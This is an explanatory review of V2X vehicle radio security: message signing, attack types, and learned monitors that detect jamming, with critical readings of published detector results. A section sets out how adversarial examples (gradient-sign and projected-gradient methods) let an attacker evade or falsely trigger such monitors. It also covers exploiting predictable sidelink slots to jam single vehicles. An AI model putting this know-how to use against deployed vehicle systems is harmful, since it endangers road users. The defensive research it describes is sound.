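# Jamming and spoofing of learned monitors for vehicle-to-everything radio: attacks, defences and safety assurance

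## What do vehicles tell each other by radio, and why add a learned monitor?

Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, is the exchange of short radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, traffic lights and other roadside equipment, pedestrians' phones, and more distant computer networks. Its main purpose is safety. Cameras, radar and lidar detect only what is in their line of sight, but a radio message can arrive from a car round a bend or behind a lorry. Neacsu, in *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*, gives two typical uses of Volkswagen's version, warning drivers of a broken-down vehicle after a blind curve and of sudden congestion.

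Anyone with a transmitter can drown out radio messages, which is called jamming, or get a receiver to accept something false, which is called spoofing. Digital signatures prevent some of these attacks. To address the rest, researchers have spent more than a decade building learned monitors, which are machine-learning models that check a radio link or its messages and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

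### One message, from sender to receiver

Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway, and a lorry hides its brake lights from the driver of the car behind the lorry. The braking car's on-board unit, which holds its V2X radio, has been broadcasting safety messages throughout the journey. North American standards call this type of message the Basic Safety Message (BSM), and European ones call it the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond*, by Boualouache and Engel, describes both as containing the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. They also include its heading and some details such as its size. The position comes from a satellite receiver, and most of the rest from the car's own sensors. The American message normally goes out ten times a second. The European one goes out between one and ten times a second,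 depending on how quickly the vehicle's position, speed and heading are changing.

The message is broadcast unencrypted, because any device nearby must be able to read it. A digital signature protects it. The on-board unit computes the signature from the message and a private key that no other device holds, then attaches a certificate (or a short reference to one it sent a moment ago). An authority issues the certificate, which certifies that the matching public key belongs to a legitimate V2X device. The receiving unit checks that the signature fits the message, that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts, and that the message is fresh. Changing even one bit of the message in transit makes the signature check fail.

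A permanent certificate would let anyone with a few receivers follow a car across a city, so each vehicle switches between short-lived certificates that do not name it. In the American design, each vehicle has about twenty valid in any one week. A public-key infrastructure issues and manages the certificates. Misell (2026), in *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, traces the European one to a design by the American engineering body IEEE, modified for the European market. To exclude an offending vehicle, the American design relies on published lists of revoked certificates, while the European one mostly refuses the vehicle new certificates and lets the old ones expire. In both designs, the authority learns that a vehicle is sending false data largely from other vehicles' reports, which is why wrongful accusation is a worry.

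In the motorway example, the second car's unit has verified the message, placed the sender some way ahead in its own lane, and warned its driver. Most functions now on the road or in trials do no more than warn. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) reports in *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* that operators at trial sites in Texas and Utah demonstrated red-light violation warnings, protection for pedestrians and cyclists, and signal priority for emergency vehicles in the summer of 2026. Cooperative adaptive cruise control feeds messages from the car ahead directly into speed control so that vehicles can follow each other closely, which means a false value can affect the brakes without any action by the driver.

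### Two radio families and the reserved slot

Two incompatible kinds of radio carry these messages, both in the band around 5.9 GHz. The older is IEEE 802.11p, a variant of Wi-Fi known as DSRC in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe. Before sending a message, an 802.11p unit listens until the channel is quiet, then waits a short random time.

The newer family, cellular V2X or C-V2X, grew out of the mobile-phone standards LTE and 5G. It can reach distant services through base stations, but safety messages travel over its sidelink, a direct vehicle-to-vehicle connection that needs no network coverage. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything (C-V2X)* (2026), a set of teaching slides, dates the LTE version to 2017 and the 5G version to 2020. The 5G version supplements LTE-V2X, which still carries periodic safety broadcasts. The 5G radio serves groups of vehicles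 and newer uses such as sharing planned manoeuvres.

Sidelink radios do not wait for quiet. They divide the channel into a grid, with time cut into steps of one millisecond and frequency, in the slides' example, into subchannels 2 MHz wide. A 10 MHz channel has five subchannels side by side and a standard BSM fills two of them, so two messages fit into each millisecond and about 200 into each tenth of a second. With no base station to hand out places on the grid, each vehicle finds its own by a procedure called semi-persistent scheduling:

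1. It listens for a while and records which places its neighbours occupy.
2. It predicts which places will be busy next. This works because safety messages are periodic, so a neighbour heard at a given point in one cycle will probably transmit at the same point in the following cycle.
3. It picks a place that it expects to be free or nearly so, and announces the reservation in a small control field sent with each message.
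4. It keeps that place for a randomly chosen number of messages, between 5 and 15, and then selects again.

At ten messages a second, a reservation lasts between half a second and a second and a half. During that time, anyone who has heard one or two of the messages knows to the millisecond when the next will come and on which frequencies. The scheme depends on this predictability, since neighbours can only avoid slots they can predict. A jammer can use it to jam one vehicle's slots and leave the rest of the channel alone. It also helps a defender somewhat, because a message missing from a reserved slot is a definite event that a monitor can count. On 802.11p the messages are still roughly periodic, but the random delay makes their timing less exact.

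The Rochester slides treat the contest between the two families as over. They list a range of about 600 metres for LTE-V2X against 300 for DSRC, and automatic retransmission for LTE-V2X only. This is a fair account of the engineering case and the direction of American policy, but it does not describe European roads.

### How much of this is on the road in 2026

Europe has the largest count of equipped vehicles in the sources used here, and most of its direct vehicle-to-vehicle communication uses the Wi-Fi family of radio standards. In *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe*, Böhm (2025) put the count at 2.5 million, which is about one for every hundred of the European Union's around 250 million cars. Böhm was speaking for C-Roads, the platform through which European road authorities coordinate their deployments.

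Böhm gave about 3,000 roadside units in November 2025, while the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) gives about 5,900, citing C-Roads data from January 2026. Two months of construction can't explain the gap. Böhm's slides may have used an older number. A Toyota engineer whom Traffic Technology Today reported on in 2026 also gave 2.5 million vehicles and about 3,000 units, so the two round figures seem to be repeated together. The Commission's number is better documented. According to the same analysis, services cover 32,700 km of the trans-European road network, 12,000 km of it only through the mobile-phone network. Authorities have also registered more than 4,200 on-board units in vehicles such as maintenance trucks, emergency vehicles and buses.

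All this has happened without a binding European specification. The Commission adopted one in 2019, but Parliament and Council objected and it never took effect. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes a replacement as still at the stage of workshops and a supporting study. In the meantime, road authorities and carmakers published a common profile for ITS-G5 in September 2025.

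The United States has settled by regulation which radio technology vehicles may use, but has deployed little of it. GAO (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that few automakers had produced vehicles able to exchange safety messages. Under the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), a notice from the federal radio regulator, C-V2X is the only technology permitted in the 30 MHz between 5.895 and 5.925 GHz, and authorisations for DSRC roadside units end on 14 December 2026. Few roadside units will be affected, since the same notice describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse" and counts 124 active licensees nationwide.

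USDOT's 2024 plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, aims to deploy vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio nationwide. According to Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?*, its milestones are 20% of highways and 25% of major intersections by 2029, double those shares by 2031, and completion by 2036. The flagship federal programme, worth $60 million, has three sites. The Texas and Utah sites held readiness demonstrations in July and August 2026, and Arizona's was planned for later in the year. Carmakers' own vehicles took part in both completed demonstrations, which USDOT presents as evidence that the roadside equipment works with factory-fitted radios as well as aftermarket ones.

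China also chose the cellular family. Its industry ministry set aside 5.905 to 5.925 GHz for LTE-V2X in 2018. In 2024, the ministry and four other government bodies selected 20 cities or city groups for pilots that link vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services.

Deployment affects the evidence on monitors because, where few equipped vehicles meet each other, there are few recordings of ordinary V2X traffic to learn from and even fewer of attacks.

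### Which attacks a signature stops

Boualouache and Engel list more than a dozen named attacks on vehicle networks. These can be sorted into four groups by what a monitor must notice.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Does a signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Emits radio energy so that receivers lose legitimate messages | No. There is no message left to verify |
| False content from an insider | Uses valid credentials to sign untrue positions, speeds or hazards | No. The signature is genuine |
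| Impersonation | Sends messages under another identity, or under several at once | Yes against outsiders, only partly against insiders |
| Satellite-position spoofing | Transmits counterfeit navigation signals, so that the victim computes a wrong position | No. The victim then signs the wrong position itself |

The signature mainly protects against outsiders. Misell notes that European messages travel as simple Wi-Fi packets, which anyone can send with a cheap hobbyist chip, so without certificates anyone could report cars that don't exist. A receiver uses the certificates to discard messages made up by unregistered devices, and the time stamp to reject most old messages that someone has recorded and replayed.

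An insider is an attacker who holds valid credentials, perhaps because they own an ordinary equipped car and have tampered with its on-board unit or the sensors that feed it. The certificate establishes that a legitimate device sent the message, but not that the message is true. *Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021) points out this limit for authentication methods in general. The privacy design also helps insiders, because a car that holds twenty valid certificates can use them all in the same minute and appear as twenty cars, unless its hardware prevents this. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

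In satellite spoofing, the vehicle that sends the false message is itself a victim, with an intact unit and valid credentials. The receiver gets a correctly signed but wrong position, much as it would from a lying insider, but revoking the sender's certificates would punish the victim. An accidental fault, such as a poor satellite fix between tall buildings, looks similar. Engineers call all these cases misbehaviour, and misbehaviour detection means checking whether correctly signed messages are true.

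### Where fixed rules run out

The obvious way to check a signed message is to test whether its contents are physically possible. Plausibility checks do this with fixed rules, rejecting a message if it reports a speed of 600 km/h, a position far beyond radio range, or a jump of 200 metres since the sender's last message. These rules need little computation, are easy to explain, and catch obviously false claims.

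Satellite positions are ordinarily off by a metre or more, so a rule's threshold has to allow for honest error, and an attacker can keep its false positions within that allowance. For example, a rule might predict each position from the previous message's position and speed, and reject a difference of more than one metre. A sender that shifts its claimed position by an extra half metre in each message would pass every check, and after 70 messages, sent over seven seconds, it would appear 35 metres from where it really is. Tightening the threshold to 30 centimetres would stop this attack, but it would also flag many honest cars under bridges.

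The lie shows up only across a sequence of messages, where its errors all lean the same way, while honest errors vary in direction. An engineer who thought of it could write a rule for that, and another for an attacker who alternates direction, but there would still be combinations of speed, heading, signal strength and neighbouring traffic that nobody has thought of yet. A learned monitor is meant to avoid the need for a new rule for each attack by fitting the pattern of normal behaviour, or the difference between normal and hostile behaviour, from recorded or simulated data. Boualouache and Engel argue for this approach because attackers have become more strategic, and their systematic search found 92 papers on learned misbehaviour detection. That count shows that researchers find the idea attractive, but not whether the models hold up against an attacker who knows they are there.

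Monitors sit at three places along a message's path:

- At the radio layer, in the vehicle or a roadside unit, the monitor's inputs are physical measurements such as signal strength, noise, how busy the channel is and how many expected messages fail to arrive. This is where jamming shows.
- At the message layer, usually in the receiving vehicle and after the signature check, the inputs are the contents of the messages, often a run of them from the same sender. False positions and false senders show here. An alarm can lead the vehicle to ignore the sender, and it can also trigger a report.
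- The back-end authority, a remote server tied to the public-key infrastructure, has only the reports. It can compare the accounts of many vehicles, which no single car can do, and it decides on revocation.

The consequences of a mistake depend on where it is made. A wrong alarm in the vehicle may suppress a genuine warning for a few seconds, while a wrong decision at the authority may shut an honest vehicle out of the system.

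### How to read a monitor's score

Most learned monitors are either classifiers or anomaly detectors. A classifier trains on examples labelled "normal" and "attack" and learns to tell them apart. An anomaly detector trains only on normal data and scores each new input by how badly it fits that data. In principle, an anomaly detector can detect attacks that nobody has recorded, but it will also react to rare, harmless events such as a funeral procession.

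Both usually produce a number, and the designer picks a threshold above which the number counts as an alarm. Two measures then describe the result. Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags:

recall = flagged attacks / all attacks

The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags:

false positive rate = flagged normal inputs / all normal inputs

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

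These numbers are easy to misread because normal messages far outnumber false ones. A car with 100 equipped neighbours, each sending ten messages a second, receives 3.6 million messages an hour. Suppose one in 10,000 is false, and a monitor has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, which would look excellent in a paper. The monitor catches 342 of the 360 false messages but also flags about 3,600 honest ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten are wrong. A real system would combine several messages before acting, which helps if the errors are independent but hardly at all if the same bridge causes all of them. AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over all thresholds, including those no carmaker could tolerate. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can still have poor recall at the very low false positive rates that a vehicle needs.

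### Adversarial examples

All of these measures assume that attacks in use resemble attacks in the test. An adversarial example breaks that assumption on purpose. It is an input that someone has changed slightly, and deliberately, so that a model gets it wrong. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input written as a list of numbers, for instance the positions, speeds and headings in a sender's last twenty messages. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is for the true label and which training reduces. The gradient ∇L shows, for each number in x, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how fast. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus. The attacker therefore changes every number in x by the same small amount ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

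Such small changes matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of 200 inputs by a weight of magnitude 0.1 and sums the results. Changing each input by ε = 0.05 in the worst direction moves the total by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move it by about 0.07. A monitor may therefore be steady under ordinary sensor noise and still fail under a disturbance no larger than that noise if an attacker chooses its direction. Neural networks are not linear, but many are close enough to linear over small input changes for the same effect to occur.

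The iterated form takes many smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The clip operation moves any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit. This method, called projected gradient descent, corrects its direction along the way, so it usually finds stronger attacks than the single step does within the same limit. It often starts from a random point and is a common minimum test for a defence.

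An attacker can use the same calculation for evasion or to induce a false alarm. Raising the loss pushes the model towards "normal" if x is a real attack, and towards "attack" if x comes from an honest vehicle. An anomaly detector has no labels, so the attacker pushes the anomaly score itself down or up.

Computing ∇L requires the model's internals, including its weights. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs, or train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead. Attacks developed on a substitute often work to some degree on the original, since models trained for the same task tend to make related mistakes. White-box attacks are plausible for V2X because the same monitor ships in every car of a model line, so an attacker can buy one and take it apart to reach the monitor. Observing outputs from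 outside is harder, because a car does not normally broadcast which nearby vehicles its monitor has flagged as untrustworthy.

The perturbation should also be physically realisable, meaning that a real transmitter or sender could produce it, and published attacks differ a good deal in how closely they meet this condition. The formula changes the monitor's input directly, which a real attacker can't do. A sender controls the fields of its own messages, its transmit power and its timing, but it can influence the signal strength that another car measures only crudely, through power and distance. It also can't alter one speed value without making the next position look odd. An attack that ignores these limits may still expose a weakness in the model, but its success rate is not an estimate of how well it would work on a road.

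## How does a learned monitor detect jamming?

A monitor at the radio layer has to infer jamming from its effects, mainly lost messages. But messages are also routinely lost without jamming, because the sender is too far away, a lorry or building blocks the path, or two cars transmit at once on a crowded channel. The monitor can easily detect that messages are missing, but it is hard to determine why.

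How hard jamming is to detect depends on the jammer. A constant jammer raises the energy on the channel all the time. A random or pulsed jammer switches on and off. A reactive jammer stays silent until it senses another transmission and then transmits over it, so it adds energy only when the channel is already in use.

### Inputs, from message counts to raw radio samples

The coarsest input is the packet delivery ratio, the share of expected messages that arrive intact. Any jammer that does real harm lowers this ratio, and a receiver can compute it without special hardware. The calculation requires the number of expected messages, which is simple to work out in America because the message rate is steady. The European rate varies, so a receiver must estimate it or count only the packets that it detected but failed to decode.

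Detection based on the delivery ratio is also slow, because the monitor must count enough messages to distinguish jamming from random loss. Suppose a healthy link carries ten messages a second and loses 10% of them at random. The chance of losing four or more in a given second is 1.3%, so a monitor that raised an alarm at 40% losses would give a false alarm about every 80 seconds. Counting over two seconds cuts the chance of losing 40% or more to about 0.04%, but adds a second of delay. *Cooperative Jamming Detection Using Low-Rank Structure of Received Signal Matrix* (2025) lists late detection as a drawback of detectors based on delivery ratio or signal strength.

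Signal strength, the power that reaches the antenna, helps a monitor interpret a low delivery ratio. Suppose a car receives three of the last ten messages from each of two neighbours. The first neighbour is 40 metres ahead in plain view, and the messages that got through arrived at −60 dBm, on a logarithmic scale where each step of ten is a tenfold change in power. The receiver's own noise is around −95 dBm, so the signal is 35 decibels, or about 3,000 times, stronger than the noise. A basic safety message needs a margin of roughly 10 decibels, so distance can't explain the seven losses, and something else was probably transmitting at the same time. Interference at −65 dBm would be enough, because it would cut the margin to 5 decibels. The second neighbour is 600 metres back, round a bend, and its messages arrive at −90 dBm, only 5 decibels above the noise. Receiving three out of ten messages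 is normal for a link that weak, even without a jammer.

Xu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, tested a detection rule on small sensor radios, not vehicles. They recorded which signal strengths normally accompany which delivery ratios. The rule flagged any case where delivery fell below 65% and the signal was stronger than 99% of normal readings would be at that ratio. It flagged every jammer they tried. Signal strength alone had failed because a constant jammer produced about the same average as a busy legitimate sender. They also tested a version that uses distance to the sender instead of signal strength, which would suit V2X because every safety message contains the sender's position.

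Crowding complicates the rule because a hundred cars transmitting at once can also produce strong signals and poor delivery. A monitor can therefore also measure the noise level between transmissions and the channel busy ratio, which is the share of time the receiver finds the channel occupied. Heavy losses are more suspicious on a nearly idle channel than on a full one. Neither measurement is enough by itself. *Machine Learning-based Jamming Detection for IEEE 802.11* (Puñal, Aktaş and colleagues, 2014) reports indoor Wi-Fi tests in which a constant jammer showed up in only about 30% of the noise readings. A reactive jammer left the noise unchanged and hardly affected the busy ratio.

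The signal-to-noise ratio is finer, because a receiver can measure it message by message. Engineers usually include interference in it:

SINR = S / (I + N)

The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio is S/(I + N), where S is the power of the wanted signal, I is the power of all interfering transmissions and N is the receiver's noise. If the ratio falls suddenly while S stays the same, I has risen. But a monitor cannot tell from the ratio whether the interference comes from an attacker or from a badly placed roadside unit. Under the heaviest jamming, the receiver cannot measure the ratio because it no longer recognises the start of a message.

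V2X radios divide their channel into dozens of narrow subcarriers, and to decode a message the receiver estimates how the path has altered each one. A jammer that hits only a few subcarriers distorts those estimates while barely changing the overall signal strength. The receiver already computes the estimates, but many radio chips do not expose them to other software. In industrial networks, *CITADEL* (2026) used only these estimates and flagged 97.1% of the time windows containing attacks absent from its training, with a false positive rate of 0.4%.

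The most detailed input a monitor can use is the raw samples of the radio wave. A 10 MHz channel yields about ten million pairs of numbers a second, or 40 megabytes at 16 bits per number, whereas the delivery ratio is a single number. Software usually converts the samples into a spectrogram, an image that plots time against frequency and shows power as brightness. A steady tone appears as a line and wideband noise as a haze. *Detecting 5G Signal Jammers Using Spectrograms with Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (2024) notes that this works even when the signal is too weak for communication. *DT-DDNN* (2024), a detector meant for connected vehicles, examines the short synchronisation signal that a 5G base station repeats so that devices can find it, and checks it for both selective jammers and those that cover the whole band. Using raw samples requires a receiver that can output them and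 a processor that can run a neural network on them continuously.

### Learning the boundary from labelled examples

When Puñal and colleagues applied the 2005 rule to Wi-Fi, jammed and normal samples overlapped so much that they could not find a usable threshold. Adding more measurements would help in principle, but nobody can draw a boundary by hand in six dimensions. They trained a supervised classifier to find one, using a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees:

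1. Every second, record six measurements: noise, busy ratio, delivery ratio, the longest gap between received packets, and the weakest and strongest signal among the neighbours. Label the second "jammed" or "normal", according to whether the experimenters' jammer was on.
2. Build 50 trees with some randomness in each. A tree is a series of up to ten questions, such as whether delivery is below a certain percentage. The training procedure picks the measurements and thresholds that best separate the two labels.
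3. In use, run each new second through all 50 trees and combine their answers into a probability of jamming. Above 0.5, raise an alarm.

In an office, Puñal and colleagues detected 98% of the seconds with a constant jammer and 94% of those with a reactive one, at false positive rates below 2%. They then switched on a busy Wi-Fi network nearby. The training data had not included such traffic, and the false positive rate rose to 27% for the model trained on the constant jammer and 46% for the one trained on the reactive jammer. After they added recordings of such traffic to the training set, both rates fell below 1%.

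The same thing happened outdoors. The team parked two cars at opposite ends of a car park and drove a third between them at up to 25 km/h. A forest trained on data from the car park detected the constant jammer reliably and the reactive one a little over 80% of the time. A forest trained only on office data flagged more than half of the normal seconds as jammed. The test used ordinary Wi-Fi radios in a car park, not V2X radios in traffic, but no other detector in this section has been tested in conditions closer to real driving. The result implies that a carmaker would need training data from tunnels, traffic queues, city streets and any other conditions its customers drive in.

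Adding more inputs does not remove this dependence. In *JamShield*, Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues (2025) collected 40 measurements from several layers of a Wi-Fi network in a laboratory, without vehicles, and kept the 20 most informative. Their system chooses among six types of classifier. Against constant, random and reactive jammers that did not adapt to the detector, it reached 90.3% recall with a false positive rate of 3.9%. Its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 88.5%. About a quarter of the samples were attacks, far more than on any road, so precision on a road would be lower even with the same recall and false positive rate. The team also worked late at night to keep neighbouring networks out of the data, which removed the source of confusion that had made the forest fail in the office.

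JamShield switches to another classifier when recall drops below a threshold of about 0.9. Recall is easy to check in the laboratory but not on a deployed device, where nobody knows how many attacks the monitor has missed. The system labels new data by clustering, which groups similar samples without being told what they are. This seems a weak substitute for true labels, because a clustering method from the same family did much worse than the supervised classifiers in the car park.

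### Studies of vehicle links

The best-known result for 5G vehicle communication has a similar limit. *Deep Learning-based Smart Radio Jamming Attacks Detection on 5G V2I/V2N Communications* (Bousalem, Silva and colleagues, 2023) studied the link between a vehicle and the base station that connects it to roadside equipment and the wider network. The vehicle was a small robot car with a 5G modem, standing at a fixed distance from the base station in a laboratory. While the network sent the car data at a steady 20 megabits a second, a jammer transmitted bursts of 100 to 300 milliseconds, every five or every ten seconds.

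One model detects jamming from changes in throughput, the amount of data received per second, and uses no radio measurements. A neural network with five hidden layers takes ten successive changes and sorts them into three classes: no jamming, jamming bursts every five seconds, or bursts every ten. It was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 79% for the best of six simpler models.

The paper also gives a false positive rate of 2.06%, but this number is doubtful. In all ten rows of its results, the false positive rate and recall add up to exactly 1. Their definitions don't require this, because the false positive rate is measured on normal samples and recall on attacks. The reported figure is probably the share of attacks missed. The results for each class are more useful, and show that the model recognised every normal test sample as normal. However, all the normal data came from one four-minute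 recording of a steady stream to a stationary car. A moving car's throughput changes as it passes buildings, and the experiment did not test whether the model can tell those changes from jamming.

Safety messages between vehicles travel over the sidelink or 802.11p, and Bousalem and colleagues note that the earlier vehicular detectors they reviewed were all for 802.11p. *Generalized Jamming Detection in NR V2X Using Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) is one of the few papers to address 5G V2X since then, so there is the least evidence for detectors on the sidelink, which American regulators have chosen.

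*JaDe* (Abhishek and Gurusamy, 2021) describes an 802.11p detector that relies entirely on packet losses. It considers a reactive jammer, which transmits whenever it observes a packet in the air. Abhishek and Gurusamy summarise the record of dropped packets in statistics that keep all its information about the drop probability, then train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. According to Bousalem and colleagues, the training data had two features and came from a network simulator. Abhishek and Gurusamy report that the detector is effective, but in a simulator the designer sets how many packets an unjammed link loses. On a road, that number changes with distance, traffic and the surroundings, and a detector with only loss statistics has little information to correct for these changes.

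### Using relative speed to tell a jammer from interference

In *RF Jamming Classification Using Relative Speed Estimation in Vehicular Wireless Networks*, Kosmanos, Karagiannis and colleagues (2021) sought to distinguish jamming from ordinary interference. They assumed that a jammer in a car would follow its victim, while a source of accidental interference, such as a roadside unit, stays where it is, so the two should differ in their speed relative to the receiver.

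A receiver can estimate that speed from the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency when sender and receiver move towards or away from each other. For direct approach the shift is

f_D = (v / c) · f

where v is the relative speed, c the speed of light and f the frequency of the transmission. At 5.9 GHz and 120 km/h it comes to about 656 Hz. The receiver compares what arrives with known symbols inside the legitimate message, estimates the jammer's contribution and works out its relative speed. If this equals the receiver's own speed, the source is standing still, and the method treats it as interference. If it is zero while the receiver is moving, the source is keeping pace, and the method treats it as a jammer. The resulting label becomes a fourth input to a classifier, next to signal strength, SINR and delivery ratio. Karagiannis and Argyriou (2018) had introduced the idea with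 clustering, but had assumed that the relative speed was already known.

All the tests were simulations of 802.11p radio on part of the street map of Erlangen in Germany. They covered an interfering roadside unit and two jammers that followed their target, one transmitting constantly and the other reactively. With both cars at 15 metres a second, a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training examples was right 82.3% of the time with the speed feature and 79.2% without it. The feature helped more in separating jamming from interference. With it, the classifier identified all 703 interference samples correctly and misclassified none of the 1,356 jamming samples as interference, so every error was a confusion between the two jammers. Without it, the classifier mislabelled 21 interference samples as jamming and 71 jamming samples as interference. The feature therefore removed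 every error in this simulation for a monitor that only has to detect whether there is an attack.

Despite this gain, the model still depended on its training conditions. Accuracy reached 94% when Kosmanos and colleagues trained and tested it at 25 metres a second, but fell to 67–70%, depending on the classifier, when they trained it at 15 and tested it at 25. Without the speed feature, accuracy fell further, to 55–56%.

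The perfect separation also depends heavily on the scenarios. A jammer parked beside the road has the same relative speed as a legitimate roadside unit, so the rule would treat it as one. The rule would also mistake a car in the next lane with a faulty radio for a pursuing jammer. *Vehicle Speed-Aware Jammer-Resilient Receiver for Multi-User MIMO V2X Systems* (November 2026) describes a receiver built on the opposite assumption, that the jammer is stationary and the legitimate vehicles are moving. It filters out signals with little Doppler shift, which improved data rates under strong jamming in simulation. Both assumptions are reasonable for some attacks, which is a good reason to use speed as one input among several rather than the deciding one.

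### Learning from normal traffic alone

The classifiers described so far all needed recordings of jamming, which are scarce, and learned to recognise the jammers in those recordings. Varotto (2024) argues that a model built around one assumed attack pattern may have gaps that an informed attacker can exploit. An anomaly detector avoids this assumption by training only on normal signals.

One common design is the autoencoder, which *Detecting 5G Signal Jammers Using Spectrograms* compares with a supervised network. It consists of two neural networks in sequence. The first compresses a spectrogram into a much shorter list of numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the original image from that list. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original, for normal signals only. Because the short list has no room for everything, the networks become good at the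 patterns that normal traffic repeats and remain bad at others. The anomaly score is the size of the rebuilding error,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the spectrogram and x̂ the rebuilt version. The designer then computes the score for normal recordings that were kept out of training, and sets the alarm threshold at, say, the value that only one in a thousand exceeds.

The detector's threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1% only while the road resembles the recordings of normal driving. The detector also reconstructs signals poorly when they come from a new model of roadside unit or a motorway busier than any in the data. It cannot distinguish an attack from unfamiliar normal traffic, so it needs a broad record of normal driving even more than a classifier does. Such recordings are at least cheaper and safer to make than recordings of jamming on public roads.

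In *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Joint GPS Spoofing and Jamming Detection*, Krayani and colleagues (2023) compare vehicles' radio signals with their tracks. A roadside unit learns how the signals normally change as vehicles move, and uses them to predict the vehicles' positions. When the signals and tracks no longer match, the pattern of the mismatch indicates whether someone is jamming the link to the roadside unit or spoofing the vehicle's satellite receiver. They tested the method only in simulation.

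### One model trained across many vehicles

A single car may drive for years without meeting a jammer, and may never leave one region. A fleet would see far more, but sending raw radio samples from every car to a server would take enormous capacity and could reveal where people had been. Federated learning sends the model to the data instead:

1. A server sends every participating vehicle the same starting model.
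2. Each vehicle trains its copy for a short time on its own recordings.
3. It returns the adjusted weights, the numbers inside the model, and keeps the recordings.
4. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to vehicles with more data, and sends out the result. The cycle then repeats.

In the standard method, called federated averaging, the new weights are

w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where wₖ are the weights from vehicle k, nₖ is the number of samples it trained on, and n is the total over all vehicles.

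Panitsas, Ofeidis and Tassiulas (2025), in *On-Device Multimodal Federated Learning for Efficient Jamming Detection*, built FedJam, a learned jamming detector, for Wi-Fi and 5G devices in a room of 70 square metres. The setup included no vehicles. Each device processes half a second of radio activity in two forms, a spectrogram and a series of network measurements such as signal strength, retries and delay. A separate small neural network handles each form, and a final layer combines their outputs to classify the activity as normal operation, a single-tone jammer, a pulsed jammer or wideband noise.

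On the Wi-Fi data, FedJam was 99.2% accurate with the training samples split among ten simulated participants, and 92.6% accurate with fifty, each of which had less data. In a harder test, closer to a real fleet, each participant had seen only two of the four classes, and accuracy was 96.4% with ten participants and 86.6% with fifty. Neither the devices nor the jammer moved, so training and test data came from the same places, and the car-park result is a reason not to expect 99% elsewhere.

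The comparison with simpler inputs is more informative than the headline result. A model that used only spectrograms reached 96.0% with ten participants, while JamShield's neural network, which used only network measurements, reached 58.4%, where guessing would give 25%. JamShield's own tests, which found 90% recall, set a different task. Here the model had to name the type of jammer, and Panitsas and colleagues had designed the interference to stop short of blocking the link completely. Mild jamming is visible in a spectrogram even though it leaves delivery and delay close to normal, which is the best argument here for using the finer inputs.

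The researchers could label their recordings because they knew when the jammer in the room was on. In a real fleet, a car that loses half its messages has no label showing whether jamming was the cause, and sharing weights among thousands of cars does not supply one. Federated training therefore suits an anomaly detector better than a classifier, as long as most of the recordings are free of jamming.

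### How long a decision takes

Published detection times range from a tenth of a second to several seconds, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Detector | Where the data came from | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Puñal and colleagues | Wi-Fi in an office, and in a car park with one moving car | 1 s, or 3 to 5 s with averaging |
| Bousalem and colleagues | 5G in a laboratory, stationary robot car | 0.11 s reported |
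| *JaDe* | Simulated vehicular network | Long enough to estimate a drop rate |
| Kosmanos and colleagues | Simulated 802.11p on city streets | One sample every 0.1 s |
| JamShield | Wi-Fi in a laboratory | One sample every 0.5 s, plus computation |
| FedJam | Wi-Fi in a laboratory | 0.88 s |

The FedJam figure is the most complete, covering 0.50 seconds to collect the data, 0.35 to prepare it and 0.03 to run the model. A faster processor for the neural network would therefore hardly reduce the total. The 0.11 seconds for the 5G detector probably covers only computation. A model that uses spacing to distinguish bursts five seconds apart from bursts ten seconds apart needs more than five seconds of data.

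Waiting longer before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. Puñal and colleagues found that most of their random forest's errors in the car park lasted a single second. Averaging the predicted probability of jamming over three seconds raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. A stricter rule, which raised an alarm only after five positive seconds in a row, cut the false positive rate to about 0.05% but missed more attacks, especially by the reactive jammer. Combining this rule with a five-second average brought recall for the constant jammer back to 97%, with a false positive rate of 0.08%. In five seconds, a car at motorway speed travels about 150 metres.

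## How does a learned monitor detect false messages, false senders and false positions?

A falsified message, unlike a jammed one, arrives on time with a valid signature, so a monitor has to find evidence that its content is untrue. *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, defines misbehaviour as incorrect content in V2X messages. The definition excludes denial of service and radio-layer faults, such as transmitting at the wrong rate.

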